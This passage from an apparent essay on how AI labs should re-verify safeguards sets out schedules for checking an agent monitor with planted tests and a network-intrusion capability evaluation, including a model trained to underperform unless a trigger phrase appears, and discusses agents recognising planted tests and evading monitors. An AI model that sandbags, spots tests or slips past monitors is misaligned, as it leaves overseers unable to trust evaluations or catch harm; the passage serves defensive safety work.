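- If the monitor misses a live planted test, agents lose access to sensitive systems until staff find the cause. Staff then run the repaired monitor on every session since the last live test it passed, usually several thousand.
- If a reader finds a harmful session that the monitor missed, staff write 100 planted cases of that kind and search for similar sessions.
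- If a full re-verification is overdue, agents lose the same access until it is complete.

After four passes in a row with the same agent model, the owner may extend the interval from 90 days to 120, as long as the random samples and the outside check support this. After any failure, the interval returns to 90 days. A lab that changes models every three months would never qualify for the extension, which is reasonable because success with one model is weak evidence about the next.

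### A schedule for a dangerous-capability evaluation

The second safeguard is a 60-task evaluation of whether a model can break into a well-defended computer network. The lab treats a low score as evidence that the model can't, so the most dangerous faults are those that make a capable model look weak.

| Check | When | Amount | Staff hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader check | Every run | 60 correct and 60 wrong solutions | 40 |
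| Reading failed attempts | Each round | 30 at random, two readers | 240 |
| Second attempt to raise the score | Each round | Another team, 80 hours | 320 |
| Model trained to hide its skill | Twice a year, unannounced | One model | 80 |
| New tasks | Through the year | 12, each taking 80 hours to write and try out on experts | 960 |
| Outside review | Yearly | Four months of one person's time | 620 |

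The total is 2,260 hours, or about 1.2 working years. The lab runs a round before each major release, after any trigger, and within 120 days of the previous round. The table assumes four rounds a year.

A grader can accept every official solution and still reject other correct ones, as SWE-bench Verified's did. Staff therefore read 30 failed attempts to decide whether the model or the test was at fault in each. If the test was at fault in three or more, the lab suspends the score. If the test were at fault in a fifth of all failures, this rule would catch the problem about 96% of the time.

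The second team tries to get the same model to perform better. If the second team solves at least six more tasks than the first, earlier low scores obtained with the first team's methods also lapse. The model trained to hide its skill does badly unless a prompt contains a certain phrase, and testers aren't warned when they receive it. If they report that it is harmless, the lab can't cite the evaluation as evidence that a model isn't deliberately underperforming.

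Creating new tasks costs the most, but an evaluation becomes less dependable as models approach the limit of what it can measure. In March 2026, METR (2026) had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and reported that its results increasingly depended on how it analyzed the data. It had just corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated recent models' time horizons but affected older models less. Leaving out tasks that were already public cut the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to seven, almost entirely because of a handful of tasks.

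AI can't yet do this work reliably. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The newest models came close to the required standard, so the work may take less staff time in future.

METR's trend is too uncertain to set the evaluation's expiry date. Suppose the hardest tasks take an expert 20 hours and the model's time horizon is now eight hours. At a 3.6-month doubling time, the horizon would reach 20 hours in just under five months. But ErnestScribbler found that systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so it could take anywhere from two weeks to nine months. Basing expiry on the model's score is safer. Once a model solves half of the hardest tasks, the lab stops using the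 evaluation to rule out the capability. It does the same when a round is overdue, and treats the model as dangerous until someone shows otherwise.

### Fixed limits or flexible ones?

The two schedules together need slightly more than two people. A lab with 40 safeguards would need over 40 people to check them all this thoroughly, so it has to set priorities.

Nobody has measured the failure rate of a new AI safeguard, so the lab can't use the interval formula for it. The lab would do better to start from how much harm a failure would do and whether anything else would catch it. The most important safeguards would get the full schedule, and the others would get automatic replays and one thorough check a year. The lab could adjust the intervals as it gathers evidence, but no interval could exceed a fixed maximum.

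A lab should choose some of the safeguards it re-checks at random. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if a quarter of a lab's work would fail a comprehension audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only one piece in 20 would fail, the lab would need 90 audits for the same chance. Auditors therefore also have to follow warning signs, but Bodkin and colleagues want them to report the two kinds of audit separately, because otherwise a rise in failures might mean only that auditors had got better at choosing what to audit.

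Staff need advance notice of a full re-verification so that they can arrange access and time. Live planted tests should come without warning, because they also measure how people respond. A few people must know about each test so that nobody shuts down a data centre in response to a simulated theft. Everyone else should treat every alert as real until they have dealt with it.

### Inside or outside checkers?

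A lab's own staff can start the same day and see everything, but their managers may want a release to go ahead. Outsiders also have conflicts of interest if they depend on the lab for income or access. The strongest arrangement that Bodkin and colleagues describe is a mandatory audit by someone the lab did not choose.

Outside checks can also be out of date by the time they are published. Rein and Kaufman had three weeks of deep access and interviewed about a dozen staff, but their public account, which appeared on 22 October, described OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on 21 July. An outsider's yearly visit therefore can't replace the lab's own frequent checks.

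Readers may also be unable to judge an outsider's conclusions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that evidence had been redacted. Labs have a further reason for secrecy about monitors, because a detailed list of what a monitor misses would help anyone trying to evade it.

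A separate team inside the lab should do the routine checks, and outsiders should test that team's work once a year. The outsiders should bring planted cases that the lab has never seen, so that nobody can have tuned the monitor to them. They should also be free to publish the date of the test, the kinds of harm they tested and whether the safeguard passed.

### Is it worth the effort?

If a researcher costs the lab $500,000 a year, the two schedules cost about $1.1 million a year. They would pay for themselves by preventing one $110 million loss per century. A small company might reasonably decide that it can't afford this, but it should then give its agents less access instead of assuming that its monitor works.

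A more difficult objection is that staff may learn to recognise planted tests, and an AI monitor or agent may recognise them too. The lab can measure this by mixing 50 planted sessions with 50 real harmful ones and asking people, and separately a model, to tell them apart. Someone guessing would get 60 or more of the 100 right about 3% of the time, so a score that high suggests the lab should replace the planted sessions. New ones made by altering real sessions should be harder to spot than invented ones. This approach is weakest for rare harms, because the lab may have no real examples to imitate.

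Frequent checks can also become a routine that people do without thinking. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating the people who oversee agents and training them to recognise fatigue. Holding people accountable may also help. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions verified more and showed less automation bias. The owner can also test the checkers, for instance by switching off the monitor for a harmless set of sessions and seeing whether they notice at the next re-verification. If they don't, the lab should change the procedure before adding more checks.

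Building new safeguards is sometimes a better use of engineers' time than re-verifying old ones. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of harmful sessions when it works but is down a quarter of the time without anyone noticing, so that it catches 67.5% overall. Checks that cut its downtime to 2% would raise this to 88%. Adding a second monitor with the same detection rate and downtime would raise it to 89% if the two failed independently, but only to 74% if they always went down together, for example because they read the same faulty log. The value of a second monitor therefore depends on whether the two share weaknesses, which the lab has to test. If a monitor catches only half of harmful sessions even when it is working, the lab should replace it, because more frequent checks would not improve that rate.
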